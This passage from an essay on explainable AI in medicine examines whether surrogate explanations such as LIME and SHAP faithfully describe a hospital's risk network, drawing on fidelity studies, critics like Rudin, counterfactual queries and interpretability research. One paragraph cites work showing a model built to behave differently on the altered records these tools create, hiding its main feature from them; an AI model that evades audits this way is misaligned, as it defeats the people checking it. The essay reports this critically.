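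Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish local fidelity, which is agreement near one case, from global fidelity, which is agreement everywhere. They say global fidelity would imply local fidelity. That is true if the surrogate matches the original everywhere, but a surrogate that matches it 95% of the time can still disagree with it near a particular case.

The hospital also has to decide who counts as similar to her. Even if the sixty patients are a random sample, the group is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 46%. Narrowing it to young women with asthma and normal blood pressure might leave five patients. But a fidelity test needs only the two models' outputs, so the hospital can add any asthmatic patient's record without waiting to learn what happened to the patient.

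A surrogate can also agree with the original model often without imitating it. If the network rates 90% of patients as low risk, a surrogate that rates everyone as low risk has a fidelity of 90%. Accuracy alone can also raise agreement. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with three imaginary, unrelated models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model in at most 60% of cases, while the 75% model must agree with it in at least 70%, even though neither imitates it. To test for this, the paper proposes building a second surrogate in the same way from a different original model. If the second surrogate agrees with the first original as often as the first surrogate does, the agreement comes from general accuracy.

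When the output is a risk rather than a label, the size of the error matters too. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measure both. Their decision fidelity is the share of matching labels, and their score fidelity is the average of

1 − | original model's risk − surrogate's risk |

This second measure, score fidelity, is almost always high for a rare outcome such as death from pneumonia. In the earlier invented example, a risk below 2.9% counted as low. If the network gives a patient a risk of 1.8% and the surrogate gives her 5.2%, the score fidelity is 0.966, even though her risk is low according to the network but not according to the surrogate.

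A surrogate for one patient has to match the network on the altered copies of her record as well as on the record itself, so the hospital should measure both. A formula that always returned 1.8% would match the network perfectly on her own record without explaining how the network reached that number.

### The trade-off between brevity and faithfulness

Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out a great deal, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Research on automatic summaries has found that the further a summary moves from the original's details, the more often it contains statements that the original does not support. Søgaard argues that surrogates face the same trade-off, and that building one amounts to minimising

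mismatch with the original model + λ × size of the surrogate

where λ sets how much fidelity one is willing to give up for a shorter explanation. LIME's objective has the same form.

A surrogate that a patient or doctor can follow has to be thousands of times smaller than the original, and at that size it may well lose something important. Søgaard notes that some methods can remove 19 out of every 20 weights from a network with only a small loss of performance. But in a network with a million weights, that still leaves 50,000, which is too many for a person to follow.

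A surrogate can lose two kinds of fidelity to the original model. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) calls them completeness and soundness. A complete explanation contains enough information to work out the model's output, and a sound one is true of the model. "Your asthma lowered your score" is far from complete, but it is sound if the network behaves that way. Most patients can accept an incomplete explanation, but an unsound one tells them something false.

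A short explanation loses less soundness if it covers fewer cases. LIME can use as few as five terms because its formula only has to work for cases close to one patient's. Markus and colleagues say that explanations of a whole model are less accurate for individual predictions than explanations made for the individual case. However, a formula made for one patient may not hold for another similar patient, and the hospital has to build and check a new one for every patient who asks.

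In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) encountered the trade-off in a clinical project. Their model uses 207 rules to predict whether a woman will develop a swollen arm after radiotherapy for breast cancer. To make its predictions easier to follow, they grouped its 79 inputs into 29 factors, such as smoking and tumour size, and scored the factors with their own weighting scheme. People who tried the explanations found them clearer and more useful than the raw rules. But when the researchers altered the inputs to see which ones changed the prediction, a simple count of how often each input appeared in the rules identified those inputs better than the weighted scores did.

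### Imitations that fail and explanations that conflict

A surrogate can also fail to match the original model even when it is large enough to do so. Stanton and colleagues trained "student" networks on the outputs of "teacher" networks, and in several experiments the two had the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. The student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images when both were small networks that read handwritten digits, but on only about 77% when both were larger networks that sorted pictures into 100 categories. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training schemes reached 86% agreement.

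The researchers then looked for the cause of the mismatch. More training images helped only a little. Even on the images used to train them, the students agreed with their teachers 79% of the time after a normal amount of training and 83% after about 17 times as much. But when the researchers started a student's weights a little over a third of the way towards the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%, which showed that a closely matching set of weights existed and that ordinary training had not reached it.

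The 77% figure does not apply to a hospital model, because two networks can disagree in many more ways about 100 categories than about high and low risk, and the pneumonia network of the 1990s was tiny by comparison. More usefully, some students were more accurate than their teachers, so they did not copy them exactly. A surrogate's accuracy in predicting what happens to patients is therefore no evidence that it matches the network.

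A hospital might try to get around the problem by running several explanation methods and checking whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested how often six methods agree, using data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, which divides the difference between a case's output and an average output among the case's details. The other four trace how the output responds to small changes in the input, which requires access to the network's internals.

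Agreement between the methods varied widely. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For the news articles, most pairs agreed on both the word and its position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, however, LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top image regions. Some of the results that show milder disagreement also overstate how well the methods agree. The defendants' records had seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three.

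Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described two explanations of the same refused loan that disagreed about whether the applicant's bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it. In a separate online study, people in 86% of the responses either settled such conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

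LIME and SHAP can give numbers of different sizes and both be correct, because LIME's numbers are slopes and SHAP's are shares of a total. But if one method shows asthma lowering a patient's score and another shows it raising the score, the doctor should not give the patient either explanation until someone has checked the original model. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because LIME and KernelSHAP both alter the input and can make the same mistakes.

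### Recent results in health care

Qureshi and colleagues published the most direct recent test in July 2026. They trained random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on four public health datasets covering caesarean births, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. LIME's surrogates gave the same label as the forests in 92% to 98% of cases on three of the datasets, but in only 54% on the fourth. All four tasks had yes-or-no answers, so 54% is not much better than tossing a coin. Because the method and the type of model were the same throughout, a hospital can't rely on a good fidelity figure from somebody else's data.

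A version of SHAP for tree-based models had a perfect score fidelity of 1.000 in the same study. The contributions it assigns add up to the model's output by construction, so this result was almost guaranteed. The result doesn't show that changing one detail would change the output by that detail's contribution.

*An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* (2026) separately measures how stable LIME's explanations are and how well they fit the model, two properties that people often confuse. The model detects attacks on hospital computer networks, so the data are not about patients, but the method is the same. Across 100 cases, the top three features overlapped almost completely when the researchers repeated LIME (0.97 out of 1), but its formulas fitted badly. They accounted for only about a third of the variation in the model's outputs near each case,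 and their predicted probabilities were off by 0.35 on average.

LIME had nevertheless found features that mattered. Replacing the feature it ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its prediction by 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a feature chosen at random. A surrogate of this quality might justify telling a patient that her asthma mattered, but it would not justify saying that she would have been above the cut-off without it.

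*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, warns that small changes in LIME's random sampling can produce materially different explanations of the same input, and describes this as a serious limit on its use in high-stakes decisions. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, also a 2026 review, adds that LIME's explanations may contradict each other for similar patients. The evidence on medical images is harder to judge because Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability*, a short ethics essay from March 2026, mentions a 2025 meta-analysis that found low fidelity there, without giving figures.

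### Choices that change the explanation

Much of this variation comes from settings that somebody has to choose, and a patient will probably never hear about them.

How closely a surrogate matches the network depends partly on the cases it learns from. A tree fitted to one hospital's patients may match the network poorly at another hospital. LIME generates its cases by switching details on and off at random, which can create patients who could not exist, such as a woman with a dangerously low oxygen level and no other sign of illness. The network may behave erratically on such records, and LIME's formula has to fit that behaviour too. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, training student models on random noise or unrelated images made them match their teachers less well.

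The number of altered copies also matters. Umbrico and colleagues used 1,000 per patient, *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (2026) reports between 5,000 and 10,000, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their tests. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting LIME explanations involves uncertainty that users should not overlook. More copies reduce the uncertainty from random sampling, but they do not correct for unrealistic copies or a wrong width σ.

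The width σ can change what a patient is told. Suppose the network lowers the log-odds of death by 0.7 for asthma when a patient is breathing normally, and not at all when she is breathing fast. Our patient is breathing normally, and her score is −4.0, which is low risk because it is below the cut-off of −3.5. The network would score her −3.3 without asthma, so she would not be low risk. LIME's formula has a single term for asthma, so it averages over the two situations. If the program alters the two findings independently and nine-tenths of the weight falls on copies with normal breathing, the term is about −0.63. Subtracting this from her score gives −3.37, which is also above the cut-off. If σ is larger and only half of the weight falls on those copies, the term is −0.35, and her score without asthma would be −3.65, which is still low risk.

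The limit on size can remove asthma from the explanation. A formula with room for only three details will leave asthma out if three others have larger effects. Asthma can also be left out if her record lists an inhaler. The two entries nearly always occur together, so a small tree fitted to past patients may test for the inhaler instead of asthma.

### Detecting a bad surrogate

The hospital should measure fidelity on records it did not use to build the surrogate, and report it separately for patients with asthma. For a LIME formula, it should measure the fit on new, slightly altered copies of the patient's record. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating each explanation's faithfulness and showing it to the user. They also say that some models are so nonlinear, even near a single case, that no short linear formula will be faithful. A poor local fit is a sign of this, and it may be best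 to try a different kind of surrogate or not to use one.

An evaluation should also compare the surrogate with a trivial rule, such as giving every patient the network's most common output. If a tree agrees with the network on 95% of patients and the trivial rule agrees on 94%, the tree has captured very little of the network's behavior beyond its most common output.

Repeating the procedure with new random samples, a different σ and a different limit on size shows how much the explanation depends on those choices. If the asthma term changes sign from run to run, nobody should use it. Even a stable term may be wrong, as the hospital network study shows.

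The most useful check for this patient, and one of the easiest, is to rerun the original network with her asthma entry changed. The result should be close to the −3.3 her surrogate implies. If the network's score barely moves, the surrogate is wrong about the one detail she asked about, whatever its average fidelity.

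## Checking whether the surrogate's explanation holds for the original model

A surrogate's explanation of the score for the woman with asthma can be false even if the surrogate agrees with the network about nearly every patient. Some critics think hospitals should therefore stop using surrogates to explain networks. Others reply that people can learn something true about a complicated model from a simple one. Whichever side is right, someone has to examine the network itself to find out whether asthma lowered this patient's score.

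### The case against explaining an imitation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations drawn from a second model "must be wrong". If a readable surrogate computed exactly what the network computes, the hospital could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate that cannot replace the network must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin thinks that people who can't tell which ones have no reason to trust any of them.

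A surrogate that is wrong about some patients may still be right about this patient. The hospital has both models' outputs for her, so it can check whether they agree. A LIME formula only has to fit records like hers, so it could explain her score even if it couldn't replace the network.

Rudin's more serious objection is that two models can agree while using different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear model that captures their effects badly can use race to compensate. COMPAS itself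 may not use race at all. Rudin would rather call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen make a similar complaint in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). A person asks for the reasons for a decision, and the organisation gives her another model's reasons as if they were the same. They compare this to a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why he didn't get parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he hadn't. This explanation fits every decision the clerk looked at, but others might fit them too. If all the successful prisoners had worn blue T-shirts, the clerk would have dismissed this as a coincidence because he knows something about judges,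 but a program that fits surrogates can't draw on such knowledge.

A false explanation can do harm even when the decision was sound. In one medical example, a patient gets a low place in the queue for a kidney because a model predicts that the transplant is less urgent. An explanation program lists age and gender as important factors, and campaigners condemn the model as sexist. If only the surrogate used gender, the campaigners are wrong to blame the original model for using it.

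False reasons also lead people to make bad plans. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a network to choose students and explains its decisions with a straight-line approximation. An applicant with a very high test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. LIME would fit a new line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen think this is worse, because applicants who compared their explanations would find that the school had told them different rules.

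But a hospital can honestly give different patients different explanations. If asthma lowers the network's estimate only for patients who are breathing normally, "your asthma lowered your score" is true for our patient but false for another asthmatic patient who is breathing fast. The hospital would mislead patients only if it presented one patient's formula as a rule for everyone.

Unlike the clerk, who cannot put the same prisoner before the judge again with a diploma added to the file, a hospital can rerun a network on the same patient's data with some inputs changed. LIME does this thousands of times for each patient. The comparison with the clerk therefore works best against a surrogate that somebody has fitted to stored records and never checked. Babic and Cohen accept in a footnote that letting people run the original model on different inputs can have limited benefits.

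The critics would prefer hospitals to use readable models in the first place. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed an unreadable one. Babic and Cohen think readable models are sometimes less accurate, including in medicine, and that people should face this trade-off openly. For pneumonia, the readable additive model matched the best networks, which supports Rudin. But changing models would help only future patients, and this patient is asking about the score the network already gave her.

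### Simple models that are useful but false

Hatherley and colleagues defend surrogates partly by pointing out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match the process behind the experts' judgements. Babic and Cohen had already considered a version of this argument. They say that we accept such explanations from judges because judges may not know their own motives, whereas the actual reasons for a readable model's output can be given. They are right that the inaccuracy of human explanations is a poor reason to give a false explanation when a true one is available. With an unreadable network, however, the hospital first has to find out whether the surrogate's explanation is false.

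In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Andrés Páez compares simple surrogates to the "toy models" of physics and economics, which scientists often learn from despite knowing they are false. He takes understanding a system to mean being able to use it, draw correct conclusions about it and say what it would do if things were different. On this view, a surrogate that gives people these abilities is valuable even if it works differently from the original.

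Páez's main medical example is a random forest that classified patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Researchers extracted a small decision tree from it and gave people a questionnaire about high-risk groups and about what would change a prediction. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. As Páez describes it, this result shows that people could read the tree. To meet his standard, they would also have to predict correctly what the forest would do.

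Páez accepts that a surrogate may not use the same features as the original and that many different surrogates can be equally accurate. In another of his examples, researchers studying decisions to release or detain defendants before trial built a checklist from only two facts, the defendant's age and whether he had previously failed to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests trained on 64 features. The checklist was trained separately from the forests, and its accuracy does not show which of the 64 features they relied on.

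The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that methods like LIME are a kind of scientific idealisation, a deliberate distortion that makes the important causes easier to see. Emily Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), takes up this idea but objects that Fleisher shows only what the methods aim for, not that any particular surrogate achieves it.

The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles never interact. Physicists can add the interactions to the calculation and confirm that they make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure the interactions matter, so physicists use a different law. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The model saved computing time by cutting off pollution from roads after 5 kilometres, but it let pollution from farms travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution relative to roads, and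 the distortion was later removed.

On the theory that Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She turns this into a test called elimination:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y contained in I

Removing any of the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant should leave the original model's decision unchanged. This test requires more than matching outputs, because it also checks which inputs the surrogate left out. Sullivan wrote that she knew of no existing experiment that captured it.

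Suppose the surrogate for our patient mentions only asthma, age and breathing rate. The pneumonia network used 46 findings, so the hospital would have to replace different combinations of the other 43 with ordinary values and check that the network still rated her low risk. There are about 8.8 trillion combinations, so the hospital could test only a sample. It must also change her asthma, age and breathing rate and check whether the rating changes, because a network that rated everyone low risk would pass the first test even though her asthma made no difference to its output.

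### Changing one entry and running the network again

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher of science James Woodward argues that an explanation shows how an outcome would have been different if its causes had been different. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second.

Doctors can rarely test a patient's body so cleanly, but a hospital does exactly this when it reruns the network with only her asthma entry changed. The effect of that entry on her score is

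effect = f(her record) − f(her record without asthma)

where f is the network's score in log-odds. The surrogate puts this at −0.7 (−4.0 with asthma, −3.3 without). An explanation drawn from the surrogate holds for the network if the network responds in the way the explanation claims.

How closely the network has to match the surrogate depends on what the doctor wants to tell her. If the network scores the altered record at −3.45, asthma lowered her score by 0.55, less than the surrogate's figure of 0.7. The doctor could still say "you are low risk because of your asthma", since without asthma she would have been above the cut-off of −3.5. If the network scores the altered record at −3.6, asthma still lowered her score, but she would have been low risk without it, so that statement would be false.

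The hospital can do this without inspecting the model's weights, but it needs permission to run altered records and a way to do so without changing the patient's real file. If the software takes data directly from the medical record, staff may have to ask the manufacturer to run the altered records for them.

The same test would clarify the dispute over COMPAS. An investigator with access to the system could change a defendant's race while keeping his age and criminal history fixed. If the system does not take race as an input, "because he is black" is a false description of its calculation. The system could still treat racial groups unequally through other inputs, but that is a separate charge that needs different evidence.

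A surrogate can help a hospital choose which changes to a patient's findings are worth trying on the original network. A hospital that can query the pneumonia network directly hardly needs this help for changes to a single finding, because it could try them all. But the network's 46 findings make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and each finding may have many possible values.

### Asthma and an inhaler that always occur together

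Suppose that in the hospital's records, every patient with asthma has an inhaler prescription and nobody else does. Our patient has both and scores −4.0. An otherwise identical patient with neither scores −3.3. The network could produce these two scores in several ways.

| How the network uses the two entries | Her real record | Only asthma changed to "no" | Only the inhaler removed | Both changed |
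|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the score | −4.0 | −3.3 | −4.0 | −3.3 |
| The inhaler lowers the score | −4.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Each lowers it by half as much | −4.0 | −3.65 | −3.65 | −3.3 |
| They lower it only when both are present | −4.0 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Either one is enough to lower it fully | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 |

Every patient in the records has both the asthma and inhaler entries or neither, so the five networks all give the same score to any given real patient. If these are the only entries in doubt, a surrogate that subtracts 0.7 for asthma matches all five networks perfectly on these patients, and so does one that subtracts 0.7 for an inhaler. Testing the two surrogates on another thousand patients of the same kind would not show which is right.

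The hospital can tell the networks apart only by testing records with one entry changed, and one such record may not be enough. If asthma is changed and the inhaler is kept, the score is −3.3 whether the network uses asthma alone or uses the two entries only in combination. The hospital has to remove the inhaler separately to tell which. If either entry is enough by itself, neither single change moves the score. Staff who tried only single changes would then conclude that both entries were irrelevant, even though together they account for the whole 0.7.

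No past patient's record lists only asthma or only the inhaler, so a tree fitted to those records, like the parole clerk, can't separate the effects of the two entries. LIME can separate them by using altered copies of a record, but if its formula has only one term for each entry, it would not clearly distinguish the last two cases in the table.

The difference can matter to patients because someone with mild asthma may have no inhaler, and someone with another lung disease may have one. If developers deleted the asthma entry to make the network safer, a network that used the inhaler would still rate patients like ours as low risk. Our patient's doctor might also wrongly tell her that the hospital had fixed the problem.

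### Altered records and real bodies

Querying the original network with altered patient records has one of the same limits as LIME. An altered record may describe someone who could not exist, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, and the network's output for that record may have little bearing on its decisions about real patients.

People can also exploit this weakness. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP by making the model behave differently on the unrealistic records those methods create. A hospital is unlikely to encounter such a trick, but its queries should still describe patients a doctor might see. A woman with asthma and no inhaler is a realistic patient, even if the hospital's records include none.

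A query also doesn't show what would happen to the patient's body. Changing the asthma entry raises the network's estimate of her risk of death from about 1.8% to about 3.6%, but this doesn't mean she would be in more danger if she had never had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the 1990s records did better because of their treatment, and querying the asthma entry wouldn't reveal that.

Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide how to change their habits, because lower cholesterol together with less smoking affects whether they count as high or low risk. Those changes may well be good for patients, but the evidence for that has to come from medicine. The tree shows at most how the forest's classification would change, and Páez says that such surrogates don't supply the missing information about causes.

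### Models that agree on ordinary patients

All five networks in the inhaler example fit the records equally well, so the records cannot determine which one the hospital will get. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens with real medical models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which first appeared in 2020. They trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training.

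In one study, models for detecting diabetic eye disease did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their performance varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Models for identifying skin conditions also had similar overall scores but differed more on some skin types. The standard tests had not revealed that the models worked differently.

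A high fidelity score on ordinary patients has the same weakness. It shows that the surrogate matches the network on the patients the hospital tested, but several networks that work differently might also match the surrogate on those patients. A hospital should therefore also repeat its queries whenever the manufacturer retrains the network. The new version may be just as accurate but respond differently when someone changes the asthma entry.

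A surrogate can use different steps from the network and still answer the patient's output question correctly, provided it matches the network on every possible record, including altered ones. For example, one program might add two numbers and triple the sum, while another triples each number and adds the results. They give the same answer for every input, so they also agree about what would happen if either number changed. The problem is that hospitals measure fidelity on a limited set of records and then use the surrogate to explain what would have happened for records outside that set.

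### Looking inside the original model

Researchers can run into these problems even when they study the network's own weights. A prominent example is *Circuit Tracing*, a method for following the steps by which a language model chooses its next word. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published it in March 2025.

A single unit inside such a model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so studying units one at a time reveals little. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the results of some of the model's internal calculations. This network had far more units, only a few of which were active at once, and many of its units corresponded to a recognisable idea. The researchers replaced the original units with these new ones, then explained how the resulting "replacement model" worked.

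The replacement model is a kind of surrogate that imitates the original's internal workings as well as its outputs. In tests on a small language model with 18 layers, the largest replacement chose the same next word as the original about half the time. Matching the original is hard because a language model has thousands of words to choose from and errors build up from layer to layer, but the replacement still often fails to reproduce the original's behaviour.

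To study a single piece of text, the researchers copied some internal values from the original model and added a correction wherever the replacement differed from it. These corrections guarantee that the two outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right, just as SHAP's perfect score in the earlier health study was no evidence for SHAP. The researchers warned that the replacement might reach the same results in a different way.

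The researchers got better evidence by changing the original model and watching what it did. In one case, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and signs of liver trouble to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The surrogate's explanation traced the answer, disturbed vision, to units associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can cause this symptom. When the researchers suppressed those units in the original model, it suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

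This applies Woodward's idea to a step inside the model. It can reveal things that changing a patient's record cannot, such as whether the model had reached a diagnosis before it selected a symptom. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital may not have. The researchers had full access, and they said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried.

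### Whether explanations help doctors

Some researchers would judge explanations by whether doctors who receive them make better decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from an AI system. Some also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Those who saw the maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's output, and they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

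A randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, is less encouraging. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the same model with highlighted images raised it by 4.4.

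The researchers had also built models with deliberate faults, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw explanations, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance. The explanations could highlight parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians did not use this to correct the error. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way.

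The two experiments are compatible. A saliency map can improve a radiologist's decisions by drawing her attention to the right part of the lung, even if it shows very little about how the network used that part to reach its answer. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why a photograph might show a husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

An accurate explanation can also fail to help the patient. If it shows that a model relied on her age instead of her lungs, it protects her only if her doctor notices and acts on it. Doctors may find "Asthma lowered the risk" easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray, because they can compare the statement directly with what they know. Jabbour and colleagues did not test explanations in words, so their study cannot show whether doctors would do better with them.

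People's trust in an explanation is even weaker evidence that the explanation is true. Hatherley and colleagues defend surrogates, but they cite a study in which people reported about as much trust after empty explanations as after real ones. They also cite work in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow a computer uncritically or worsened the combined performance of person and machine. Hatherley and colleagues suggest remedies, such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. These may reduce blind reliance, but they cannot correct a false explanation.

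A study by Wang and Yin (2021), which Hatherley and colleagues also cite, comes closer to measuring whether people understand the original model. Explanations helped its participants predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A hospital could test its own doctors the same way by showing them the surrogate's explanation, asking what score the network would give the same patient without asthma, and then running the network. If a doctor predicts the wrong score, the surrogate may be bad or the doctor may have misread a good one. Comparing the surrogate's own prediction with the network's score would show which.

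## Why an explanation of the output leaves the weights unexplained

Suppose the surrogate has passed all these checks, so the doctor can truthfully tell the patient that her asthma kept her below the cut-off. The patient replies that she still can't see why a computer would count asthma in her favour. She is asking the origin question, and more tests of the surrogate won't answer it.

### A thermostat wired to a garage door

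In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which set off an effect now, from structuring causes, which set the system up to respond in that way. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a visit to a friend's house, where the garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that started the motor.

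That is the triggering explanation, and the visitors could know every physical detail of it without knowing why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. The wiring would be the same whether somebody did it to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

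In the hospital, the woman's record is the trigger, and the surrogate shows which details in it lowered the score. The surrogate also shows how the network would respond to other records, so it describes part of how the network is set up. But it doesn't explain how the network came to be set up that way. Similarly, a full wiring diagram of the friend's house would show that the thermostat is connected to the garage door, but not the dog's role in how that connection came about.

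The two explanations are compatible because they explain different things. Ludwig (1993) notes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a structuring cause is also the triggering cause of something else, namely the system's being connected in that way. The surrogate explains why this patient's score was low, whereas the origin question is why asthma lowers scores in this network at all.

Nobody deliberately connected asthma to a lower score, so the network is less like the thermostat than the rat in another of Dretske's examples. The rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the light produces a state in the rat's brain that has no connection with pressing. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, that brain state makes the rat press. A neuroscientist could trace the whole path from the rat's eye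 to its paw, but to explain why it leads to pressing rather than some other movement, she would have to mention the food the rat received in the past. Similarly, to explain why the network connects asthma to a lower score, she would have to mention the patients in its training data who lived and died.

Dretske used the distinction to argue that people's beliefs explain their actions as structuring causes. Ludwig rejects this, imagining a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. This person has no history of learning, but we could still explain what he does by citing his reasons. This is a strong objection to Dretske's theory of action, but not to the distinction itself. The example even helps to separate the two questions, since we can explain this person's present behaviour without appealing to a past.

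### The same weights with a different past

Søgaard makes a similar argument about networks. There is a tiny chance that an untrained network's random starting weights would exactly match those of a network trained on thousands of records. The two networks would calculate the same output for every patient, and an expert would find them equally easy or hard to understand. Søgaard concludes that a network's inference opacity does not depend on its training history.

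A surrogate can't show how a network got its weights. The hospital builds the surrogate from outputs alone, so the same procedure would produce the same surrogate for both networks, with −0.7 for asthma each time. Yet asthma lowers the score in the trained network because of what happened to earlier patients, and in the other network by luck. Querying a network with altered records or studying its internal workings can't distinguish these origins either, because any account of what the weights do now is equally true of both networks.

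An accurate network almost certainly did not arise by luck. If each of 600 weights had a one-in-ten chance of landing close enough to its trained value, the chance that all of them would do so is one in 10⁶⁰⁰. The weights are therefore excellent evidence that some training took place, but much poorer evidence of which records produced them.

*Historicity and Explanation* (2019) gives the example of the Hawaiian Islands, which lie in a line with the biggest island at the eastern end. The usual explanation is that the Pacific plate moved over a hot spot that produced one volcano after another, and the youngest island is the biggest because it has had the least time to erode. A map alone doesn't show this, but geologists can work backwards from the map using what they know about plates and erosion. Researchers have no comparable general way to work back from a network's weights to its training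 records, though they can sometimes recover fragments of them.

### One weight and three patients

A model with a single weight is enough to show the difficulty. Let the weight be the model's estimate of the risk of death, starting at 0. After each patient it moves halfway towards the outcome, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived:

new weight = old weight + ½ × (outcome − old weight)

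If the first two patients die and the third survives, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, then to 0.375. If the survivor comes first, the weight stays at 0, then rises to 0.5 and 0.75, so the same three patients in a different order produce an estimate twice as high.

With only the records of the two deaths, the weight is 0.75, so the survivor's record contributes the final weight minus 0.75.

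| Method | Order of outcomes | Final estimate | Estimate without the survivor | Effect of the survivor's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway steps | 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| Halfway steps | 1, 0, 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Halfway steps | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plain average | Any | 0.667 | 1 | −0.333 |

Anyone who has the records can work out what the survivor contributed to the plain average. In stepwise training, the same record may have a large effect or none, and working out which also requires knowing the order of the records.

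Working backwards from the weight is no easier. A model that ends at 0.375 may have been trained on the outcomes 1, 1, 0 or on 0, 1, 1, 0, because a survivor at the beginning doesn't change a weight that starts at 0. The weight may also have started at 0.75 and been trained on one survivor, or started at 0.375 and had no training, which is a miniature version of Søgaard's random draw.

Halfway steps exaggerate the effect of order, since real training usually takes much smaller steps and goes through the data many times. If the weight moves a hundredth of the way each time and the program goes through the three patients 500 times, the estimate ends at about 0.663 with the survivor last and 0.670 with the survivor first, both close to the average of 0.667. Both changes are needed to get this result. Using halfway steps for 500 passes would give about 0.43 and 0.86, which are further apart than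 after a single pass. With small steps and only one pass, the weight would barely move from 0.

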